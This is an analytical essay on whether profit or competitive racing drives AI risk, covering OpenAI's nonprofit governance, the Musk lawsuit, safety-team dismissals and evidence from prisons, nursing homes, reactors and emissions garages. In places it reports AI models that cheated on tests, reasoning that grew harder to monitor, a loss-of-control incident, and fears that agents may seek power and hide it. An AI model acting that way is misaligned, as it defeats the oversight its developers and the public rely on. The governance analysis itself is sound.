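The name "Not for Private Gain" comes from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which rule out "the private gain of any person". To a lawyer, the phrase describes what a charity may do with its assets. But it also sounds like an attack on greed, and someone who saw it on a placard could easily conclude that AI would be safe if nobody made money from it.

Press coverage and official statements made the outcome sound simpler than it was. In May, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was "reversing course". The campaigners wrote only that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction". They counted the profit caps as definitely removed and none of the other five safeguards as yet secured. In October, the Delaware Office of the Governor announced in *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI "remains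 a non-profit". That describes the charity at the top, but the company that builds and sells the models has shareholders whose profits are uncapped. The Delaware Department of Justice promised "ongoing primacy" for the safety mission throughout OpenAI, but under the terms it had agreed, the mission takes priority only on safety and security issues.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was far more dismissive, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is an obvious exception, although he returned within days.

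The letters are more careful than these statements. They describe which decisions the charity controls, who can enforce its duties, and what remains unknown. Someone who read only the headlines would have learned whether OpenAI was a nonprofit, and might have mistaken that for an answer about safety.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's slogan was that Altman "stole a charity". He had helped found OpenAI and given it $38 million, then left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused him control. In 2024, about a year and a half after launching xAI, a for-profit competitor, he sued OpenAI. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit company.

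After a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on May 18, 2026. The jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, because he had known about the alleged breach for longer than the three years the law allows. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him, as OpenAI had argued, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

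The verdict therefore supports neither Musk's account of OpenAI nor the company's own. Musk wrote that the only question was when the theft had happened, and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026). He also accused the judge of handing out "a free license to loot charities" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The trial dealt even less with catastrophic risk. Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, according to SecurityWeek. But Stuart Russell, Musk's only expert witness on the technology itself, told the court about misalignment and described a "winner take all" struggle as a threat to humanity. His warning is closer to the race diagnosis than to Musk's claim that a charity was stolen. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* noted that his testimony did not by itself show that OpenAI had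 broken a particular founding commitment.

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If Musk had won everything he asked for, OpenAI would have lost its leaders and much of its access to capital. It would probably have slowed down, while xAI and the other companies carried on with the same methods.

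### Diversion or leverage

Critics of the profit diagnosis might suspect that the campaign took effort away from technical safety rules, such as compulsory tests or standards for containing models. Evidence for this is hard to find because it depends on what the campaigners would have done instead, and many of them were specialists in charity and company law. The attorneys general had authority over the deal because OpenAI was a charity, and they could not have used that authority to write rules for the whole industry even if they had ignored the restructuring.

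More evidence suggests that the campaign gained leverage. The Delaware Department of Justice wrote that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta, and OpenAI credited civic leaders as well as the offices of both attorneys general. Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, wrote that the company and the public were "better for" the changes, though he had good reason to be gracious because the company had just won approval. Among the critics, Not for Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission. In May the group had asked for the corporation's founding certificate to include a duty to the mission, and in October the attorneys general obtained one for safety decisions.

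It is uncertain how much of this the campaigners caused. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before their first letter. OpenAI also had its own reason to keep the charity powerful. Musk offered $97.4 billion for it in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a hostile takeover. Not for Private Gain cites that report in its notes and acknowledges that the charity's power over directors might mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

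The charity's legal status did give the two officials leverage over OpenAI that they lacked over other companies. During their review, they wrote to OpenAI about recent deaths connected with its chatbot. They said safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to Value The Markets' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. A week earlier, 44 attorneys general had written to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other firms, expressing "grave concerns" about the safety of children. Meta and Google have no charitable mission that the attorneys general could invoke.

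The campaign's gains are limited mainly because the agreements bind only one developer, and in Gan's model, restraint by a single lab leaves most of the danger in place. The agreements also depend on officials willing to use them. In his lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, Bonta makes claims that he could have brought against a company not controlled by a charity.

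## OpenAI's conduct under nonprofit control, 2015 to 2026

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI since December 2015. OpenAI had no investors until 2019 and has depended on them since. Its history is therefore the closest we have to a before-and-after test of whether investors make an AI developer dangerous.

### What critics said when OpenAI had no investors

From the start, Altman offered OpenAI's charitable status as a reason to trust it. He said in a 2015 interview that because OpenAI was not a for-profit company like Google, "we can focus not on trying to enrich our shareholders" but on what was best for humanity. He and Musk also planned to give the technology away, so that no single company would control it.

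In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) objected to OpenAI's plan to give its research away, arguing that openness would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is sure of it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the tests to finish first. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give her a lead big enough to make up for the time she spends testing. But if she publishes what she learns, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch the machine on while she is still testing.

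His argument assumed that AI might go from weak to superhuman very quickly and that it would be hard to control. He accepted that if progress was slow and control easy, openness would help prevent a monopoly. But he thought a monopoly, even one that ended with Google ruling the world, was not nearly as bad as extinction. In 2015, then, OpenAI's founders warned about companies serving their shareholders, while their critic worried about haste and control.

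*OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about racing. It argues that DeepMind, a for-profit venture, had been far enough ahead that it could have stopped to check its work, and that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible rival, however good OpenAI's intentions were. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the same result, because in it the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead.

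The post's other complaint was about money but not profit. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, had just given OpenAI its largest grant ever to obtain a board seat for Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky. The grant was larger than its recent grants to MIRI and three other safety organisations combined. The post's author feared that OpenAI was drawing money, attention and talent away from alignment research. The author thought it more likely than not that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, sharing the work would be good, and the main harm would be the diversion of resources from alignment.

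Both critics were making predictions, because OpenAI had not yet built anything very dangerous. They were right that it would become a serious competitor, though a race might have started without it. OpenAI later kept its strongest models private and sold access to them. Becoming more commercial therefore addressed one of the main objections to it as a charity, which was its openness.

### Why the charity took investors

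OpenAI's founders discussed a for-profit arm long before they created one. According to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that he had pushed for a for-profit subsidiary as early as 2017, provided he controlled it. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that the defence claimed he joined many such discussions before leaving the board.

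In November 2017, Brockman acknowledged in his private journal that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it planned to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Judge Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry when she allowed the case to go to trial.

OpenAI had no shareholders to press the founders at that point. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, gives the usual explanation that the founders wanted capital because they had realised they could not develop the technology competitively without much more of it. OpenAI needed billions of dollars because it had decided to be at the front. A charity content to study alignment, or to follow a few years behind Google, would not have needed that much. This supports the race diagnosis as an account of why the change happened, although some of the founders may also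 have hoped to get rich.

In 2019, the charity kept control of new companies that sold stakes to investors. Employees moved from the charity into one of those companies and received equity too. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and capped their profits at up to 100 times their investment. For Microsoft, which eventually committed $13 billion, a cap at that level would have been $1.3 trillion, so it would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Below the cap, an extra dollar of profit was worth as much to investors and staff as it would have been at a company without one.

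### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure wears down a company's social purpose. Their explanation concerns companies with many small shareholders. With invented prices, it goes like this:

1. A company gives up some profit in order to pollute less, and its shares trade at $100.
2. A bidder who would drop that policy offers $110 a share.
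3. Each shareholder would rather the company stayed clean, but knows that one small holding won't decide the outcome. Most of them feel little responsibility and take the money.
4. The directors see this coming and drop the policy themselves, to keep their jobs.

Hart and Zingales add that many directors wrongly believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, so the drift can happen even without a bidder.

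The theory as it stands doesn't fit OpenAI, because nobody could buy out the charity or outvote it. The Harvard chapter therefore proposes that pressure can come from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who hold a large stake in future profits and whom the company can't do without. OpenAI had protected its board from ordinary shareholders, who can complain or sell when they dislike a decision. Superstakeholders can do more harm, since a team of engineers can walk out and a supplier can cut off the company's computing power.

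### The board dismisses Altman and loses

In November 2023 the charity's board fired Altman for a lack of candour, but pressure from employees brought him back within days, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Two of the directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats when he returned, OPB reported in *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They later testified about the firing, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they were among several witnesses who described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board, and the new ones came largely from senior positions in government and the technology industry.

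No other event has tested the board's power so severely. On paper the board should have won, since it had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make money. But two groups had leverage over it:

- **Employees** threatened to resign in large numbers. Many held equity that they had had few chances to sell. A sale was in preparation that eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. After the firing, outside investors began to pull out of such deals and considered marking their stakes down to zero.
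- **Microsoft** offered a job to every OpenAI employee and took a central part in the negotiations. It also supplied the computers. Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without them.

The board had the power to dismiss the chief executive but not to stop the work. If it had refused to give in, it would have kept the charity's name and legal rights, while most of the researchers carried on at Microsoft, an ordinary company it did not control.

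Profit and rivalry both contributed to this defeat. Equity gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, and competition for AI researchers meant they could find jobs elsewhere. Their threat to leave would have been much weaker if OpenAI had been the only laboratory of its kind, and fewer of them might have made it if they had been paid only salaries, without equity.

The Harvard chapter admits that its account is speculation. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or may have thought the board was wrecking an organisation they believed in. The dispute was about candour, not about whether to release a particular model. It showed who had power at OpenAI, but not whether the charity's directors would have made better decisions about safety if they had kept that power.

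In 2024 OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, a team that studied how to control AI far more capable than people. It was the first of four safety-focused teams that the company dissolved over about two years, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published in October 2026. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company throughout that period. The teams' work may have continued elsewhere in the company, but several safety leaders left during those years.

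### The safety committee's first year under the agreement

The October 2025 agreement with California and Delaware left the charity's Safety and Security Committee with authority over safety decisions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared OpenAI's 20 commitments with what the public knew of its conduct:

| Critics' verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The charity can appoint and remove the company's directors; the committee can halt a release |
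| Presumed compliant | 8 | Managers meet the attorney general's office; directors on both boards receive training |
| Partly compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the company gives the charity enough staff; most directors are independent |
| Undecided or uncertain | 3 | A second director sits only on the charity's board; OpenAI publishes a yearly report |

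The group had campaigned against the restructuring and so was not neutral, but it declared no outright breaches. It marked many items "presumed" because OpenAI had published so little.

The best evidence that the committee has influence comes from its chairman, Kolter. He testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. A charity with no real power could not have achieved this much. But outsiders don't know which models were delayed, for how long or why, so they can't tell whether the delays reflected serious disagreements or a few days of extra paperwork.

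The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had their own staff to oversee the company. The charity had instead hired people to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the charity as a "grantmaking organization". It is also not known whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

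OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a voluntary document, promises to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. In May 2026 the company published a narrower policy to comply with California and European law, and left that promise out. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the newer policy. A company that worried mainly about penalties would also have left out the promise, and the charity's control evidently did not prevent the omission.

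### The critics' report card

*OpenAI Report Card* grades OpenAI on how well it has complied with the law and the agreement. Its verdict on nonprofit control and board governance is that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". Nine of the charity's 11 directors also still sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain pointed out that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

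The report card also lists directors' private interests. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Capping or removing investors' profits would not affect these interests, because the money comes from other companies. The interests are a good reason to want independent directors, but they don't show that anyone accepted a more dangerous model to make money.

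On AI safety, the report card faults OpenAI for removing references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and for dissolving the four teams. These decisions are signs of what the company's leaders cared about, but they don't measure how its models behave. The report card also treats the year's events as proof that OpenAI could never have put its mission ahead of profit. Kolter's two delays and the training pauses of August 2026 count against that claim, even if fear of another scandal explains some of them.

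Some critics want California to reopen the deal. According to the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition said Bonta should "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### Paul Christiano joins the board

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI named Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked there in its early years, as the second director to sit only on the charity's board. The deadline for the appointment was about six weeks away. The 2017 post that called OpenAI harmful had praised Christiano as one of the most careful thinkers in the field, and questioned how his work and the rest of OpenAI's could make sense in the same organisation.

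Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, which implies about 6 percent in each of the second and third years. He called his estimates subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

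He gave two reasons for concern. AI may soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligence within months. Developers also train agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. This diagnosis is mostly technical, with speed making the problem worse, and he did not mention profit as a cause. Yet he joined because he thought a developer could reduce the risk considerably on its own, by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence with outsiders. Believing that the problem is technical is therefore compatible with thinking it matters who sits on the board.

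The report card suggests that the appointment was a public relations exercise, since it came during an uproar over the Hugging Face attack and the agreement required OpenAI to appoint somebody anyway. But OpenAI could have met the requirement with a banker, and it chose a man who says publicly that its technology might kill most people. He is another part-time member, and his influence will depend on how much the committee learns before decisions are made.

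### Three dismissals and two accounts

Three weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the norms of the time, and that colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or consult outside experts. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his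 job. Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring, said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them because they put safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI replied with a staff memo and a public statement. The company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it needed a high degree of trust to do its work. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the researchers feared OpenAI might abandon a recent safety commitment, and that the company denied it was doing so.

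Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared and what the rules said. Both sides might be describing the same conduct, if OpenAI enforced a rule that staff had long ignored. Either way, an AI company's interest in keeping secrets from rivals conflicts with outside investigators' need for some of those secrets to check its safety. Korbak's work included finding out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, which a competitor would also want to know.

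*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on October 31 that twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers. In mid-November OpenAI let assessors from METR and three other organisations begin work inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers OpenAI fired had urged it to keep its promise to admit such outsiders. Letting METR in makes it harder to believe that OpenAI fired them to keep METR out, though it may still want to decide who talks to METR and about what.

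### Why the two periods are hard to compare

OpenAI's models became powerful after investors arrived, largely because investors paid for them. Before 2019, when it had no shareholders, OpenAI had no system that could break into another company's computers, so the lack of a comparable disaster in those years is not evidence that charities develop AI more safely.

The early period is more informative about motives. OpenAI had no shareholders when it set out to catch the leading laboratory, and it looked for the money to do so afterward. Later, a board with full legal control failed to remove one executive, and a subsequent board was in charge during the worst known loss-of-control incident. This record makes it hard to argue that charitable status is enough to make a developer safe.

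OpenAI's history since 2019 is that of a charity trying to govern a commercial company, not of AI built without commercial pressure, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that ownership makes no difference. The charity needed commercial money for nearly everything. Its staff held equity, its computers belonged to Microsoft, and its own wealth now consists mainly of OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion.

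A fairer test would need a charity that owned its computers, paid its staff only in salaries and had enough cash to ignore investors for years. If its board dismissed a popular chief executive and the staff still followed him to a rival, profit would look like a minor part of what happened in 2023. If the staff stayed, the campaigners who wanted stronger nonprofit control would have been right about its value, but only for a charity that could fund itself.

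## Safety records of for-profit, nonprofit and public operators in other industries

Nobody can observe how OpenAI would have acted under a different owner. In other industries, though, thousands of companies, charities and public bodies do similar work, and researchers have compared how safely they do it.

### When cutting costs harms people

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Oliver Hart later signed the open letter against OpenAI's restructuring. The three economists argue that it wouldn't matter who owned the service if a contract could describe everything the government wanted, because the government could demand the same things from a contractor as from an employee. But contracts have gaps, and the owner decides whatever the contract doesn't cover. A prison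 contract, for example, can specify how many calories the meals contain, but it can hardly list every situation in which a guard may use force.

Suppose a prison manager could save $100,000 by hiring cheaper guards, and the extra violence would do $80,000 of harm. The change would be worth $20,000 to society, minus the manager's effort in working it out.

- A private owner who manages the prison needs nobody's permission and keeps the full $100,000. It is worth spending up to that much effort on the scheme.
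- A public manager needs the government's approval. The government counts the harm, so there is only $20,000 to share, and the manager gets half of it at best. The manager's share is smaller if the government could use the idea with somebody else in charge.

If the cost-cutting effort costs $50,000, the private owner goes ahead and society loses $30,000. If it costs $15,000, the public manager doesn't make the effort and society misses a gain of $5,000. So private owners cut costs too much and public managers cut them too little.

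Private owners also have at least as much reason as public employees to improve the service, because they can charge the government for improvements and are harder to replace. Hart and colleagues therefore expect private operators always to cost less, but to provide either better or worse quality. Public ownership is clearly better only if cutting costs does nearly as much harm as it saves, and if improvements either matter little or public employees have about as much reason to make them as private owners do. When cheaper methods do little damage, as in rubbish collection, a private company is the better choice.

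Hart and colleagues thought prisons came close to meeting the conditions under which public ownership is better, though they had little evidence. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state's evaluators gave the difference little weight because the prisons may have recorded injuries differently. At a private detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor saved money by hiring former warehouse guards, who ran away and called the police when a riot broke out in 1995.

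### Nursing homes after a buyout

American nursing homes have most of the features that, in this theory, make private ownership risky. Many residents are frail or confused, families find it hard to compare homes, and the government provides about 75 percent of the average home's revenue at rates that don't depend on quality. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when private equity firms bought such homes. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually hope to sell them within three to seven years, so they have an unusually strong reason to raise profits quickly.

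The data cover about 12,400 for-profit nursing homes, including 1,674 that private equity firms bought, and 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Gupta and colleagues first compared the change in deaths at each home after a buyout with the trend at other homes. The chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2 percent of the usual rate. But the homes that were bought had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm.

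To get around this, the researchers used distance. Patients tend to choose a home nearby, and whether the nearest one belongs to a private equity firm has little to do with how ill they are. The calculation works like this:

1. Living five miles closer to a private equity home, relative to the nearest alternative, raises a patient's chance of going there by 2.6 percentage points.
2. If going there raises the chance of death by 2 points, deaths among everyone who lives that much closer should rise by 0.026 × 2, or about 0.05 points.
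3. A difference of 5 deaths in 10,000 patients is visible only in a very large sample, but once researchers have measured it they can work backwards to the 2 points.

An increase of two percentage points is 11 percent of the usual death rate. Gupta and colleagues calculate that private equity ownership led to about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years. An early version of their paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10 percent increase and 20,150 additional deaths. The version published in 2024 kept the 11 percent figure.

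The homes' spending helps to explain the deaths. After a buyout, interest payments more than tripled, and nursing assistants, who do most of the washing, moving and feeding, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient. The homes employed more registered nurses and seem to have maintained the quality of care for their sickest patients. The increase in deaths came mainly from patients who were less ill, for whom an attentive assistant may matter more. Other research had found that families respond weakly, if at all, to the government's quality ratings, so a home could provide worse care without losing much business.

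Some of the earlier studies that Gupta and colleagues describe are more favourable to private equity. One found little evidence of declining quality at five chains in Ohio, though it didn't cover deaths. Another found that buyouts increased the supply of nurses where homes faced more competition and reduced it where they faced less. The distance method mainly measures the effect on people who choose a home because it is close, although a further analysis suggested that the average patient did about as badly.

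Every home in the comparison was for-profit, so the result shows what happens when owners who want profit are replaced by owners who want it more urgently. The researchers deliberately avoided the question of how a charity would have run the same homes, because charities may have other aims.

### Reactors sold to independent companies

A similar change in nuclear power had a different result. Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that these companies would neglect safety.

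*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared reactors that were sold with reactors that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved at the ones sold. Fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction became less common, and workers received less radiation. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the new owners hadn't made them safer by running them less.

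The likely reason is that a reactor is expensive to build and relatively cheap to run, so its owner loses money whenever it stands idle. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and a $5 million repair would prevent a 30-day shutdown. An owner who sells at market prices gains $25 million by making the repair. A utility that can recover its costs from customers has less to gain from it.

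The improvement is now in doubt. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in this research's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their points in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's results show no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, so the policymakers' fears still look mistaken.

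These measurements are weak evidence about meltdowns, the danger that worries people most. Meltdowns are so rare that no comparison of this kind can detect a change in their probability, and Hausman could only presume that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of disaster. Much of the damage from a meltdown would also be an externality, because the owner could never pay for it all.

Hausman adds that the result probably depends on a strict regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep selling electricity while postponing repairs. An owner might also skip repairs if the plant was about to close, since there would be little future profit to protect. A technology company close to running out of money would presumably be tempted to neglect safety for the same reason.

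### Public operators that break the law more often

Real public bodies have budgets to defend and voters who dislike higher bills, but Hart and colleagues' basic model assumes a government that wants what is best for society. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how often public and private operators broke two American environmental laws. Their records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013.

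The table shows how much more often public operators broke the rules, adjusted for differences such as size, local poverty and past violations.

| Type of violation | Public operators compared with private ones | Absolute difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any breach of clean air rules | 9% more likely | 1 percentage point |
| High-priority breach of clean air rules | 20% more likely | 1 percentage point |
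| Breach of drinking water health standards | 14% more violations | 0.02 a year per utility |
| Failure to test water or report on it properly | 29% more violations | 0.18 a year per utility |

The absolute differences are small because most operators comply with the rules most of the time. The gap in drinking water health violations, for example, is one extra violation per utility every 50 years. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the clean air comparison to many other kinds of facility, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

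Konisky and Teodoro explain the gap by arguing that public operators find it harder to comply with regulations and face weaker penalties when they don't. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public one may first have to persuade politicians to raise water bills. Regulators also have less power to punish public operators. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy, and a regulator can't close a city's only water supply or fine the city without taking money from the public.

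A public body can also turn to its political allies for relief from regulation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes over environmental rules while building the Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption through legislation. In their 1977 paper "Can the Government Regulate Itself?", James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that it could, and suggested that people who wanted wider regulation might have to leave daily management in private hands.

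The evidence that regulators are more lenient with public bodies is weaker than the evidence on violations. Public power plants and hospitals that broke clean air rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. The differences in clean air sanctions overall, and in formal action against water utilities, were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance. Some of the gap in violations might also have other causes. Public hospitals and utilities often serve places that private companies avoid, and the researchers could adjust for that only roughly, using county-level data.

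These results do not show that profit improves an operator's record. Konisky and Teodoro call all the private operators firms, but many of the private hospitals in their comparison were probably charities, since 82 percent of their hospitals were private and Gupta and colleagues note that fewer than a third of American hospitals are for-profit. A regulator could fine these charities, like companies, without taking the money from taxpayers.

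### Garages that pass polluting cars

Hart and colleagues expected competition to help when customers can judge quality, because a company that lets quality fall will lose business. For that reason, they were more hopeful about schools than hospitals. But competition helps only if customers want the same thing as everyone else.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied the private garages that New York State licenses to test cars' emissions. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe the pollution. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can by being lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than a test that costs $11 or $27.

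In 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, the researchers found that each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, one more competitor meant that about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect didn't shrink when they controlled for mileage, model, age and neighbourhood.

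Other results point to cheating, rather than better cars in busy areas, as the reason for the higher pass rates. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults before the test, and the rules make this easier to get away with for cars from 2000 or earlier. Competition raised the pass rate most for the cars whose results were easiest to fake. New garages, which had few regular customers, became more lenient in response to competition than established ones did. Another 442 garages tested only vehicles belonging to their owners, such as city governments, universities and utilities. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby.

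*Customer-Driven Misconduct* also describes an earlier study of nonprofit liver-transplant centres. Centres with more competitors exaggerated how ill their patients were, and admitted some to intensive care unnecessarily, to move them up the waiting list. This was legal and had little overall effect on patients' health, because other centres did the same. It is the clearest case in this research of nonprofits behaving badly under competition, as one would expect if the race diagnosis is right. Carmakers seem to respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports on research that linked fierce competition to more cheating on emissions.

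### How far these records apply to AI

The profit motive did the most harm in nursing homes, where customers could not easily judge the quality of care and nobody paid owners for quality. It did no visible harm at nuclear reactors, where a fault could stop the owner's income and a regulator could close the plant. Public operators did somewhat worse than private ones where the state was reluctant or unable to penalize its own operators. Competition lowered standards where customers wanted leniency.

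For the dangers that matter most, an AI company looks more like a nursing home than a reactor owner. Customers who notice a chatbot's wrong answers still can't tell whether its successor would try to escape human control. Some may prefer the riskier product, such as an agent that finishes a job without stopping to ask permission. AI companies do lose money when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August 2026, so they share some of the reactor owners' motive for care. The strength of that motive will depend partly on whether a regulator can force them to stop.

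AI safety testing could have the same problem as the garages. If AI companies can choose among competing evaluators, an evaluator that fails a model may lose the customer to one that passes it. A charity that tested models for a fee would face the same pressure unless it could afford to turn work away.

Gaps in contracts matter too. California's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets the company and its charity's safety committee choose the safety tests. Hart and colleagues' theory implies that much then depends on who has the final say and whose losses that person counts. Their model understates the stakes because it assumes that the harm from cutting costs never exceeds the savings. An AI company that caused a catastrophe by skipping a $1 million test would do far more than $1 million in harm, which strengthens the case for giving control to somebody who counts the harm to everyone.

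But Hart and colleagues also assume that the government can see the harm a cheaper method would do, even if it could not prove this to a court. In their model, a public owner protects people by refusing to approve the method. If nobody can distinguish an AI that is reliably safe from one that merely behaves well in tests, even a public owner might approve the dangerous one.

This evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because it comes from industries where safe methods already exist. Engineers know how to filter water, maintain a reactor and clean a car's exhaust, and nurses know how to prevent bedsores, so the studies measure how faithfully different owners follow known methods. According to the technical diagnosis, no such method exists for very capable AI. Even in nursing homes, private equity ownership explains only part of the death rate. About one short-stay patient in six dies during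 the stay or within three months, and going to a private equity home adds roughly 2 deaths per 100 patients. Most of the other patients who died were old and ill, and would probably have died under any owner. Nobody knows how much of the risk from AI comes from profit incentives.

The comparison is more useful for precautions that developers already understand. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on the tests. A nursing home might similarly know how many assistants its patients need but employ fewer. An owner under less pressure might have switched the monitor on, but would still have been testing models that cheated, with no proven way to train them not to.

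## Dangerous technologies run by governments

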